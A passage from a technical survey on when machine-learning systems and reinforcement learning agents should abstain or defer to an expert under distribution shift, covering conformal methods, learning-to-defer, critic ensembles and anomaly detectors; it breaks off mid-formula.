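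Recalibration may also make the system abstain on every input it used to accept. Suppose familiar and new inputs above the threshold receive the same scores. Recalibration would then assign each of them about a 79% chance of being right. With an abstention penalty of 0.2, Chow's rule requires at least 80%, so the system would abstain on all of them. To answer the familiar inputs again, it would need a score that also used a feature that differs between the two types.

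### Reweighting the old labels

Designers can reuse their old labels under covariate shift if they know how the mix of inputs has changed. In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts conformal prediction to this case. The method needs the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how common input x is in deployment divided by how common it was in the calibration data.

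Split conformal prediction gives every calibration score equal weight when it sets the cut-off q. The weighted version gives the score of example i the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The new input's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an imaginary score of infinity. The method sorts the scores and adds up their weights from the lowest until the sum reaches 1 − α. The score at that point becomes q.

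Suppose 400 of 500 calibration photographs were taken by day and 100 at night, while 80% of deployment scenes are at night. The ratio of deployment share to calibration share is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for day and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for night, so each night photograph counts 16 times as much as a day one. The calculation then depends mostly on the 100 night photographs. The effective sample size, commonly computed as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 500 to about 154.

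Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They calibrated prediction intervals to contain the true noise level 90% of the time, then resampled the test data to make some kinds of measurement more common. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised the shifted figure to 90.8%, but results varied more between splits because weighting reduced the effective sample size.

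In practice, designers have to estimate the ratio, which takes a large set of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a similar weighting that handles label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but each looks the same as before.

The guarantee also requires that every kind of deployment input could have appeared in the calibration data. If an input was possible but rare there, its own weight may exceed α. Then q is infinite and the set contains every label, so a system that defers on large sets would ask for help. If a kind of input could never have appeared there, its ratio is infinite and there are no old labels to reweight.

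### Adjusting after each outcome

Designers who don't know how the distribution has changed can still adjust the threshold if they learn the correct answer after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by replacing the fixed error rate α with a working value αₜ, which changes at every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer at step t and 0 if it contained it. The step size γ controls how quickly the method reacts. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the value they used in their experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. A lower αₜ produces larger sets, so the sets grow after a run of misses and shrink after a run of successes. If one set in ten misses, these changes to αₜ cancel out.

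The guarantee needs no assumptions about how the data change. If αₜ falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so the next prediction can't miss and αₜ rises again. A similar argument stops it from climbing far above 1. Since αₜ stays within these limits, misses can't run ahead of or behind the target indefinitely. After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

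With α₁ = 0.1 and the same step size, the bound is 181/T, so it takes about 18,100 predictions to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. A larger step size γ tightens the bound but makes the size of the sets less stable.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show four for which a fixed α clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's success rate on these four, measured over moving windows of 500 trading days, stayed within chance variation of 90%. The method also performed well on the other eight.

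*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, the method could miss the correct answer on every unfamiliar input and still meet a 10% error target. The guarantee also depends on feedback that many systems don't receive. Volatility forecasts can be checked against the market, but a classifier that labels a medical scan healthy may never receive the correct diagnosis.

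### Comparing training inputs with unlabelled new ones

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a classifier can use unlabelled inputs to learn when to abstain, even if an adversary chooses those inputs. Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier on labelled examples. It then searches the same family for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. Rejectron rejects every input on which the two disagree, then repeats the search using the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with the original on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs.

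The proof assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the family and is the same in training and deployment. The true rule then agrees with the trained classifier on every training example, so it is one of the possible rivals. If the classifier had accepted and mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would have continued.

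Rejecting everything would also prevent errors, so the guarantee limits rejections too. Given n labelled training examples and n unlabelled new inputs, let

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the system accepts and misclassifies at most 2ε of inputs from the new distribution, and rejects at most ε of inputs from the training distribution. The number d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. For straight lines dividing points on a plane, d is 3. In that case, with 100,000 examples of each kind and δ at 0.05, ε is about 5.5%, so the bound on errors is about 11%. Large neural networks have a much higher VC dimension and would need far more data for the bound to be useful.

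Rejectron may have to reject many of the new inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues bound the rejection rate in deployment by the rate in training plus the distance between the two distributions. If 30% of inputs are of a type that never appeared in training, the bound allows Rejectron to reject all of them.

The assumption about the labelling rule matters more than the amount of data. For example, comparing unlabelled images could not reveal that the orange street signs described earlier mean something different in another city. Small imperfections matter too. If even the best rule in the family may be wrong on 2% of inputs in both training and deployment, no method can guarantee that the error rate on new inputs and the rejection rate on familiar ones will both stay below 5%.

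In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simplified variant that trains one classifier to tell training inputs from new ones and rejects inputs that look new. With a suitable threshold, it had low error rates on both the capital letters and the altered copies and rejected few ordinary letters. The copies on which SelectiveNet had failed were detectable as a group because the new data contained thousands of almost identical images.

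### Why no detector covers every shift

A fixed abstention rule could fail completely if nothing is known about the new distribution. If the classifier accepts even one input that it gets wrong, the new distribution could consist entirely of that input, and the system would never abstain and always be wrong.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a related limit in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. In their setting, an algorithm trains only on labelled in-distribution examples. It then has to classify new in-distribution inputs and flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which make up an unknown share of the inputs it receives.

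One definition of learnability for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses a family of classifiers and a set of situations. Each situation combines an in-distribution source, an OOD source and the share of inputs from each. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training examples, can bring its expected loss as close as desired to the lowest in the family. The same bound on how fast this gap shrinks must hold in every situation.

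Fang and colleagues proved different results for different sets of situations:

- **All possible situations:** Detection is not learnable if the family contains at least two different ways of dividing inputs into familiar and OOD.
- **Situations in which familiar and OOD inputs never overlap:** Detection is not learnable if, for every input, some classifier in the family flags it as OOD, the VC dimension of the family's familiar-or-OOD divisions is finite, and there is no upper limit on how many distinct inputs a classifier in the family can accept as familiar.
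- **Situations with only a finite number of in-distribution sources:** If the inputs lie in a bounded space, detection is learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each in-distribution source and any tolerance above zero, the family must contain one classifier that comes within that tolerance of the lowest loss on familiar inputs and also of the lowest loss on OOD inputs, for every OOD source that might accompany it.

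The first result has a simple cause when the two sources overlap, meaning that both can produce some of the same inputs. Accepting such an input is better when OOD inputs are rare, and flagging it is better when they are common. The training examples contain no OOD inputs, so a learner can't use them to tell which case applies.

For common neural-network detectors in the setting without overlap, Fang and colleagues found that a suitable architecture exists if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This result assumes that the loss for confusing two known classes is never greater than the loss for flagging a familiar input as OOD. Digital images meet the finiteness condition because each pixel has a limited number of possible values, but a realistic number of training images may still be too few.

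A better threshold can't get around the general limit. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for scores judged only on how well they rank familiar inputs above OOD ones. If two of the available scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, no algorithm can learn the best ranking for every possible combination of distributions.

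The positive results assume a narrower range of shifts. Detection can be learnable when there is a minimum distance between familiar and out-of-distribution inputs, the inputs lie in a closed and bounded space, and the familiar classes are learnable. Under these conditions, a detector that measures an input's distance to nearby training examples succeeds with enough data. Handwritten digits and photographs of objects are a typical example of well-separated inputs, while two collections of similar photographs may overlap.

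*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more favourable conclusions in several cases by using a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case instead of requiring one amount that is enough for all. Designers may then have an algorithm that works with enough data, but not know beforehand how much it will need.

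### What a deployed agent usually lacks

A reinforcement learning agent in unfamiliar conditions is usually missing most of the information that these methods require:

- **Correct answers from the new conditions.** The agent has only its rewards to go on.
- **Likelihood ratios.** The designers seldom know how much more common each situation has become, and the agent's own actions change which situations it meets.
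- **Prompt feedback on every decision.** A mistake may reduce the reward only many steps later. After a handover, nobody observes what the agent would have achieved alone.
- **A batch of new inputs before it has to act.** Logs may supply one eventually, but the first agent to enter the new conditions has to decide as each observation arrives.
- **An unchanged relation between inputs and correct answers.** Worn tyres, for instance, change the correct braking point.
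- **A limited set of possible shifts.** Designers can assume one, but the training data can't confirm that deployment will stay within it.

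## When handing over is worth its cost in a sequential task

A deployed agent has little besides its rewards to guide it, so its deferral rule has to compare its expected return with and without help. This comparison is simplest when the agent makes only one decision.

### A single decision

Suppose a clinic has to choose between two treatments for each patient, and the outcome is a number between 0 and 1. Past records contain each patient's characteristics, treatment and outcome, but not the outcome the other treatment would have had. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn a treatment rule from such records when the rule may also abstain. Abstaining earns the average of the two outcomes, which is the expected outcome of a coin toss between the treatments, plus a fixed bonus p.

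If the expected outcomes are g₁ and g₀, the better treatment earns their average plus half the difference between them. Abstaining therefore pays when

|g₁ − g₀| / 2 < p.

Take a bonus of p = 0.05. For a patient whose expected outcomes under the two treatments are 0.62 and 0.58, abstaining is worth 0.65 and the better treatment is worth 0.62, so the rule should abstain. For a patient with expected outcomes of 0.80 and 0.40, abstaining is still worth 0.65, but the better treatment is worth 0.80, so the rule should choose that treatment. Chow's rule has a classifier abstain when its best answer is likely to be wrong, whereas here the clinic abstains when the choice matters little, because the bonus is the same for every patient. A real expert who can recognise the better treatment would instead add most when the treatments differ widely and the learned rule picks the worse one.

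The algorithm that Sawarni and colleagues propose splits the patient records in half and uses the first half to find the best treatment rule in some family, such as small decision trees. It then collects the other rules that look nearly as good and makes each of them abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one. Finally, it uses the second half of the records to choose which of these abstaining rules to keep. It never estimates the difference between treatments for individual patients, which can be hard to learn.

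With n records, the shortfall against the best rule that never abstains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(pn) with the bonus, and in proportion to 1/√n without it. A hundred times as many records would therefore cut the bound by a factor of about 100 with the bonus and about 10 without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of abstaining, because the abstaining rule receives the bonus and the rule it is compared with does not.

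The bonus can also represent a hedge against distribution shift. Suppose the treatments' effects may have changed since the clinic collected its records, by at most α on a standard measure of distance between distributions. In the worst case, committing to one treatment loses α, while a coin toss loses half as much. Sawarni and colleagues prove that maximising the worst-case outcome is equivalent to setting p to α/2. For the first patient above, with α at 0.1, the better treatment guarantees 0.52 and the coin toss guarantees 0.55. The result covers changes in how treatments work on familiar kinds of patient, but not the arrival of new kinds.

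In another application, an existing baseline policy makes the decision whenever the learned rule abstains, which is closer to deferral. Sawarni and colleagues adopt this combined policy only if it beats the baseline in a test on separate data with a 5% false-positive rate. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this procedure found improvements more often than the alternatives they tried. With 500 or fewer records, a method that never abstains did better. The framework handles only two treatments and a single decision per patient.

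### The choice of who acts

In a task with many steps, each action also affects which states follow. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the choice of who acts as an action itself. The new decision process has the same states as the original but only two actions, "novice acts" and "expert acts".

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after action a in state s, when the coordination policy decides who acts at every later step. This return already has the price of any later help subtracted. If π_N and π_E are the action probabilities of the novice and the expert, the values of the two choices are

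N(s) = Σ π_N(a | s) Q(s, a) and E(s) = Σ π_E(a | s) Q(s, a),

where each sum runs over the possible actions. The deferral gain is E(s) − N(s). If help costs c on this step, the system should defer when

E(s) − N(s) > c.

The value of the state is then the larger of N(s) and E(s) − c. Designers who know the environment and both policies can calculate it by working backwards from the last step. If the episode consists of one answer that earns 1 when right and 0 when wrong, N(s) and E(s) are the chances that the novice and the expert are right, and the rule becomes Mozannar and Sontag's rule for classifiers.

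The gain from handing over can change even when the current state does not. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10 and each call to a remote operator subtracts 0.5. At a junction, an operator would steer the robot onto the main road, from which it can finish alone. The novice takes the main road with probability 0.9 and otherwise turns into an alley, where the robot gets stuck unless an operator drives it out.

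| Help available in the alley | Value of being in the alley | N at the junction | Deferral gain | Best choice at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator can always drive the robot out | 9.5 | 9.95 | 0.05 | Novice acts |
| An operator is free half the time | 4.75 | 9.475 | 0.525 | Defer |
| Nobody can get the robot out | 0 | 9 | 1 | Defer |

In the first row the robot can risk trying, because a mistake leads to only one later call. In the last row the wrong turn is irreversible, so the operator has to step in before it happens. The camera image at the junction and the novice's action probabilities are the same in every row, so a score computed only from them would be the same too. No threshold on that score could produce the right choice in all three cases.

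Comparing a whole episode under the expert with one under the novice doesn't solve this. The expert alone would earn 10 and the novice alone 9, so the apparent gain is 1 in every row, and the robot would call an operator even when it could safely wait.

The gain from deferring at one step can also rise if the agent defers at later steps. Suppose a shortcut runs down a steep ramp that takes four steps, and the novice would crash if it took over halfway. Handing control to the expert for only the first half of the ramp would make things worse. If the coordination policy lets the expert finish, deferring at the first step may have a large gain, but the shortcut is worthwhile only if it saves more than four steps' worth of help.

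### The price of changing hands

So far, each step of expert help has cost the same whether or not the expert was already in control. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) adds a separate cost for each change of control, because taking over requires extra mental effort from a person. The state then has to record who acted last.

If each switch in either direction carries a penalty of x, a novice in control should defer only when the gain exceeds c + x, and an expert in control should keep it as long as the gain exceeds c − x. With c at 0.5 and x at 0.2, the expert takes over when the gain rises above 0.7 and gives control back when it falls below 0.3. Between those values, whoever has control keeps it, which prevents rapid switching when the gain hovers around 0.5.

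Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues also provide an algorithm for teams whose policies and environment are unknown at the start. Before each episode, it assumes the most favourable possibilities consistent with the data so far and picks the best switching policy under those assumptions. Its total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. This works for a finite number of states and an environment that stays the same across episodes. The optimism is a drawback when mistakes are irreversible, because the algorithm may have to let the novice fail before it can detect the problem.

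Straitouri and colleagues warn that switching also adds mental load, which may worsen the expert's decisions in ways that are hard to predict from records of the expert working alone. An estimate of E(s) from such records would then be too high. Their method trains first on those records, then with the human and the machine sharing control. They tested it on a simulated driving task.

### Deferring before the damage is done

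Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, apply the sequential comparison to treatment decisions. In their setting, a hospital receives a fixed treatment policy, called the novice, which regulations may prevent the hospital from retraining. The hospital also has records of patients its own clinicians treated. At every step, the method compares deferring now with waiting one more step, allowing for further deferrals in both cases.

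The hospital doesn't know exactly how its patients will respond, so the method considers many possible models of the environment:

1. From the records, estimate how likely different models of the patients' responses are. The models may change from one time step to the next.
2. Draw a number of models at random according to those likelihoods.
3. Start from the final step and work backwards. In each state, calculate the value under every sampled model if the novice acts, and the value if the expert acts, minus c.
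4. Defer if the expert's value is higher in more than a chosen share τ of the models.

This final step uses the probability that deferral helps, not the expected gain. Suppose deferral would add 100 in one model out of ten and lose 0.1 in each of the others. On average it adds about 9.9, but it helps in only 10% of the models, so a threshold τ of 50% would leave the novice in control. Designers worried about rare disasters would need a low τ.

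Joshi and colleagues first test the method on an artificial task with eight states and 15 steps. The agent loses 5 points in one state and gains 1 in each of the others. In states 2, 3 and 4, the novice tends to choose actions that make the bad state more likely later. Between steps 5 and 12 the two actions swap effects, but the novice's choices change too, so they remain wrong. States 2 to 4 still give a point, so the immediate reward is no reason to defer there. When deferring carried no penalty, a version of the method that considered only immediate reward deferred only in the bad state. The full version deferred in the states leading up to it.

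The table shows each system's results after tuning, with the share of steps on which it deferred in brackets. The results exclude the cost of help.

| System | Artificial task | Simulated diabetes | HIV, first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method of Joshi and colleagues | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) |
| Same, immediate reward only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) |
| Same, assuming that the environment never changes | 5.6 (100%) | 34.3 (100%) | 11.0 (63%) |
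| Mozannar and Sontag's classifier method | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) |
| Novice alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 |

Looking ahead mattered on the artificial task and in the HIV case, but made almost no difference for diabetes. Joshi and colleagues say this is because the effects of treatment show up quickly in the diabetes data. On the artificial task, the novice and expert together also did much better than the expert alone, which is possible because the expert isn't better than the novice in every state. For HIV, the estimated advantage over the expert was within the margin of error, so the clearer benefit was that the expert had to decide on only about a third of the steps.

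The HIV comparison uses records from 32,960 patients. In the first case, the novice is a standard first-line therapy, and the expert is the second-line therapy that medical guidelines recommend when the virus may have become resistant. The results are estimated from past treatment, so they depend on how well the models predict what other drugs would have done. When Joshi and colleagues ignored uncertainty in the models by sampling only one instead of many, the value in the first HIV case fell from 14.8 to 9.3, while the artificial and diabetes results barely changed.

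A hospital may well have the records that this method requires, but the first robot in a changed street has none.

### Scores read from the policy

Designers who can't estimate N(s) and E(s) often use a score from the policy's own output. For each available action, a typical neural-network policy produces a raw number called a logit, written z. Softmax turns the logits into action probabilities. Suppose the logits are 3.00, 1.75 and 1.05, which correspond to probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The common scores are then:

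| Score | Definition | Value in the example | Suggests deferring when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | The largest action probability | 0.70 | Low |
| Margin | The largest probability minus the second largest | 0.50 | Low |
| Entropy | −Σ π(a) ln π(a) | 0.80 nats | High |
| Maximum logit | The largest z | 3.00 | Low |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(z) | −3.36 | High |

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. It is measured in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms. With three actions, it ranges from 0, when the policy always picks the same action, to ln 3, or about 1.10, when it picks each equally often.

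The two scores that use logits can change when the probabilities don't. Adding 5 to every logit in the example leaves the first three scores unchanged, but raises the maximum logit to 8.00 and lowers the energy to −8.36. This sensitivity can be useful if unfamiliar inputs produce small logits. But there is no guarantee that they will if the training objective depends only on the action probabilities, because such an objective does not directly determine the overall level of the logits.

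A policy's action probabilities don't estimate the chance of being right, because a policy is trained differently from a classifier. If 70% of a certain kind of image show cats, a classifier minimises the usual training loss by assigning 70% to "cat". But if two actions have expected returns of 7 and 6, a policy maximises its return by always choosing the first, even though the second is nearly as good.

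Many training methods add a reward for entropy, weighted by β, so that the agent keeps exploring. The best policy for a single decision then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(return/β). If two actions have returns of 7 and 6, the policy picks the better one with probability 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.99995 when β is 0.1. The designers' choice of β therefore changes how confident the policy looks, even when the task and the returns stay the same.

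Longer training can have a similar effect. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments*, discuss robots that draw continuous actions, such as the force of a push, from a bell curve. They note that ordinary training in a fixed environment shrinks the curve's width towards zero, so the policy becomes almost deterministic. It will then look just as decisive if the environment changes.

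Two simple states show how badly a confidence score can fail. Asking for help subtracts 0.5 from the return in both. In state A, two routes are equally good and the novice picks each half the time. In state B, the novice puts probability 0.98 on an action worth 0 and 0.02 on the expert's choice, which is worth 10.

| State | Entropy | N | E | Deferral gain | With an entropy threshold of 0.3 | Right choice |
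|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with both routes worth 10 | 0.69 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Defer | Act |
| B | 0.10 | 0.2 | 10 | 9.8 | Act | Defer |

The rule wastes 0.5 in A and misses a net benefit of 9.3 in B. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to trigger deferral in B also triggers it in A. The maximum probability and the margin rank the two states in the same wrong order. Even a poor expert can be worth consulting in B. If the expert picks the better action with probability q and the worthless one otherwise, the gain is 10q − 0.2, which exceeds the cost of help when q is above 0.07.

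State B might arise when conditions change and an action that used to work no longer does. Confidence scores can still be useful if they are low mainly where the policy has had little training and the choice matters. Researchers have studied how often that happens in the video game CoinRun and across a set of 19 environments.

### Disagreement about future reward

A value function, or critic, predicts the return that a policy will collect from a given state, or after a given action. Many reinforcement learning methods already train one. It is more useful for a deferral rule than an action probability is, because it estimates N(s) directly, apart from the effects of later help. But designers still need a way to tell when to trust its predictions in unfamiliar states.

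One approach is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree. Suppose five critics predict returns of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 in a familiar state, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. In another state they predict 2, 7, 10, 14 and 17, which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 5.3. A single critic that predicted 10 in both states would not reveal this difference.

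Disagreement among critics is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) sets out this distinction. If a fair coin decides whether the agent earns 0 or 10, well-trained critics should all predict 5. Their agreement is appropriate because more data wouldn't improve the prediction.

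Designers can account for the spread in a decision by subtracting some multiple of it from the mean. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, uses a pessimistic value of this kind during training. If a similar rule subtracted one standard deviation, the novice's value in the example would be about 9.4 in the familiar state and 4.7 in the other. If the expert would earn 9 and asking for help subtracts 0.5, deferring is worth 8.5, so the novice should act in the first state and defer in the second. But the expert may also do worse in an unfamiliar state, and then the 9 would be too high as well.

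Disagreement among critics doesn't measure how much handing over to the expert would improve the outcome. It can be high in a state where the expert would do no better than the novice, and low when the critics correctly agree that the novice is about to fail. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions, recommends using disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not as a complete anomaly score.

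### Calibrating a predicted return

A critic is calibrated in the simplest sense if its predictions are right on average. Over all the states in which it predicts a return of 10, the policy should collect an average of 10. Designers can check this by recording predictions and comparing them with the actual returns once the episodes finish.

Critics often fail this test by overestimating value. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) describes this bias in Q-learning, a common method that builds its training targets from the highest predicted value among the next actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The higher estimate is 6 three times out of four, so it averages 5.5. The error then feeds into the targets for earlier states. This bias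 is dangerous for deferral because it makes the novice look better than it is. If the novice's true value is 7 but is predicted to be 10, and the expert's value is correctly predicted to be 9, the system would not ask for help, even though help would be worth 2.

Under a stricter kind of calibration, a 90% range for the return should contain the actual return in 90% of cases. An ensemble's raw standard deviation doesn't provide such a range, because a value of 2 may be large in one task and trivial in another. *UNIQ* uses conformal calibration to deal with this. A simple version would take one state from each of several hundred held-out episodes and divide the critics' error at each state by their standard deviation. If 90% of these ratios are below 1.5, a prediction of 10 with a standard deviation of 2 becomes a range from 7 to 13.

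Such a range has the same weakness under distribution shift as any other conformal set. It also describes only the novice's return, whereas the deferral decision depends on the difference between two returns.

### Why critics can agree and still be wrong

Critics that start from different random weights may still learn to make almost the same predictions. They train on the same task, usually with overlapping data, and some methods also give them a shared target, such as the ensemble's average prediction. In a small demonstration, Sheikh and Bölöni trained two networks to reproduce a sine wave, using different widths, starting weights, batch sizes and learning rates. The similarity of the networks' outputs, on a standard measure, rose from 0% before training to 98% after.

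Training should make the critics agree on familiar states, but it may leave nothing to make them disagree when conditions change. Lin and colleagues make this point about a well-known method that trains several value functions to guide exploration. Once the agent has mastered an unchanging task, its value functions tend to coincide, so it no longer has an uncertainty estimate if the environment changes later.

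*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports the same effect under shift outside reinforcement learning, in networks that make predictions from data about connected objects. The members of each ensemble had different weights but computed nearly the same function. When the mix of inputs changed and errors grew, their predictions still agreed, and ensembling improved a standard measure of predictive quality by less than 3%. Ovadia and colleagues had found that ensembles of image classifiers performed comparatively well under shift, so results from one kind of network may not carry over to another.

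If the dynamics change, for example because the tyres are worn, the critics may not start to disagree until the car has reached states unlike those in their training data, and by then it may be too late to brake.

Designers can try to keep the critics different, for example by giving each a different sample of the data or a different loss function. Sheikh and Bölöni add a term to the training loss that rewards differences in the size of the networks' weights. On two of the three games tested, the best versions scored at least 50% higher than the unmodified methods, and on one of those two they scored at least twice as high. The tests measured how well the agents learned, not whether the critics would disagree in new conditions.

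### A test with changed dynamics

In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether critics disagree more when the dynamics change. In one experiment, they changed the mass of Ant, a simulated walking robot, and compared the variance of the critics' predictions over 100 runs with a threshold derived from runs in familiar conditions.

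Four existing methods did poorly at separating familiar from changed dynamics. PBRL and RORL failed entirely. EDAC, which trains diverse critics, separated them well after one round of additional training but rarely after the next. DARL did so only before the additional rounds. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the critics an agent already has, since all four methods are meant to handle uncertainty or improve robustness.

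The method that Danesh and colleagues propose trains the critics to behave differently when conditions change. It uses one dataset from an ordinary simulator and another from a simulator with an altered property, such as the robot's mass. On ordinary data, each critic learns to match a target made up of the current reward and its own discounted prediction for the next state. On the altered data, an extra term penalises it for matching that target:

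exp(−(prediction − target)² / 2δ²).

When δ is 0.01, the penalty is 1 for an exact match and about 0.01 when the critic is off by 0.03. Critics with different starting weights can be off in different directions, which increases their variance on altered data. The designers then widen the range of masses that count as familiar and repeat the process. In the Ant experiment, this method separated familiar from changed masses at every stage.

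Danesh and colleagues also prove that a change in dynamics must change the true value function, and conclude that the variance of the critics will reliably reveal the change. This conclusion does not follow from the proof, because the trained critics could all continue to predict the old values. The support for it comes from the experiments, where the designers had exposed the critics to simulated changes of the same general kind as those tested.

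Danesh and colleagues also measured the variance on data from the target conditions after each of three rounds of training, and ran the policy in those conditions. The return rose as the variance fell, which suggests that variance can help designers decide whether a policy is ready for new conditions. The result is weaker evidence for using variance to decide when to defer at each step, because more training could lower the variance and raise the return even if high variance doesn't mark the states where the policy does badly.

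A trial with a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, began with ten runs using a safe default policy. A new policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body walked stably in simulation, but it was not approved because the critics' variance for it on these runs was too high. After further training with up to 3 kg added or removed and a similarly wider range of ground friction, the variance fell below an updated threshold. The new policy then completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo without failures, and also carried a 3 kg load. The trial shows that an approved policy worked, but it does not show whether the rejected one would have failed. It also relied on a safe policy that could already operate the robot in the new conditions and collect the data.

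## Detecting unfamiliar states and transitions

Critics can still agree after conditions change, so designers often add a separate detector that learns from runs of the trained agent in familiar conditions. In deployment, it gives each step an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score is too high. Some detectors use only the current state, while others use a transition from one state to the next or a longer sequence of states. A detector cannot respond to a change that does not affect its input.

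### Distance from familiar states

The simplest detectors measure how far the current state is from those seen in training. Mahalanobis distance allows for the way readings normally vary together. If x is the current state, μ the average familiar state and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the readings vary, singly and together, the score is

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose a robot's speed and motor current normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. When both are one standard deviation above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is about 1. When the speed is one standard deviation above average and the current is one below, the squared distance is 20, even though neither reading is unusual by itself.

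The formula treats the familiar states as a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If the robot works in two rooms, its average position may be inside the wall between them, and that position would get the lowest score. Kernel density estimation (KDE) avoids this by checking how many training states lie close to the current one. It works less well when each state has many readings, because the training states are then spread too thinly.

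Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) is better suited to images. A neural network φ turns each input into a short list of numbers, and training adjusts the network to minimise the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² over familiar inputs, where c is a fixed centre. The squared distance is also the anomaly score. This is a one-class method, meaning that it needs no examples of anomalies. Mapping every image to c would minimise the average but make the score useless, so designers have to restrict the network, for example by removing the constant terms from its layers. Training also makes the network less sensitive to differences between familiar inputs, which may include a feature that matters later. Researchers have used Deep SVDD to trigger requests for help in CoinRun and in a benchmark of 19 environments.

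All these methods miss changes that leave each state looking ordinary. Worn tyres can change how a car handles in this way, and a camera feed that lags by half a second still shows only familiar images.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

A probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, can detect some of these changes because it predicts what should happen next. It trains several networks on familiar transitions. Given a state and an action, each network produces a bell curve of possible next states. After the agent acts, the detector draws samples from every curve and compares them with the state that actually followed. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the score is the squared error of the closest sample:

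zₜ = min ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝ‖²,

where ŝ ranges over all the samples. Suppose a car brakes from 10 metres per second, and the samples for its speed one second later are 4.8, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.3. On good tyres it slows to 5.2, so the score is 0.01. On worn tyres it is still moving at 7.0, so the score is 2.89, and the alarm can sound while the car still has room to stop. The same comparison would expose the flipped camera described by Wibowo and colleagues.

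Using the closest sample makes PEDM tolerant of randomness. If a step can turn out in two ways, some samples should land near each outcome. But where the networks' predictions are uncertain, the samples spread out, and one may land near an abnormal outcome by chance.

Ensemble disagreement uses similar networks but only measures how much their predictions differ from each other, without comparing them with the actual next state. Braking from 10 metres per second is a familiar situation, so the networks would all predict about 5 metres per second, whatever the condition of the tyres.

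### Patterns over several steps

Some faults, such as a smudged lens, produce errors that are small at each step but persist. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that one-step detectors such as PEDM are likely to miss these faults, and they designed DEXTER to find them.

DEXTER treats each reading in the last ten states as a short time series and calculates many statistics for it, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It splits the training data at random values until each point is alone, and repeats this many times. An unusual point tends to be alone after a few splits, which gives it a high score. DEXTER uses one forest per reading and averages their scores, so it may miss a change that appears only in the relation between two readings.

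A second version, DEXTER+C, accumulates the scores over time. If Aₜ is the current DEXTER score and Ā its average in familiar conditions, the running total is

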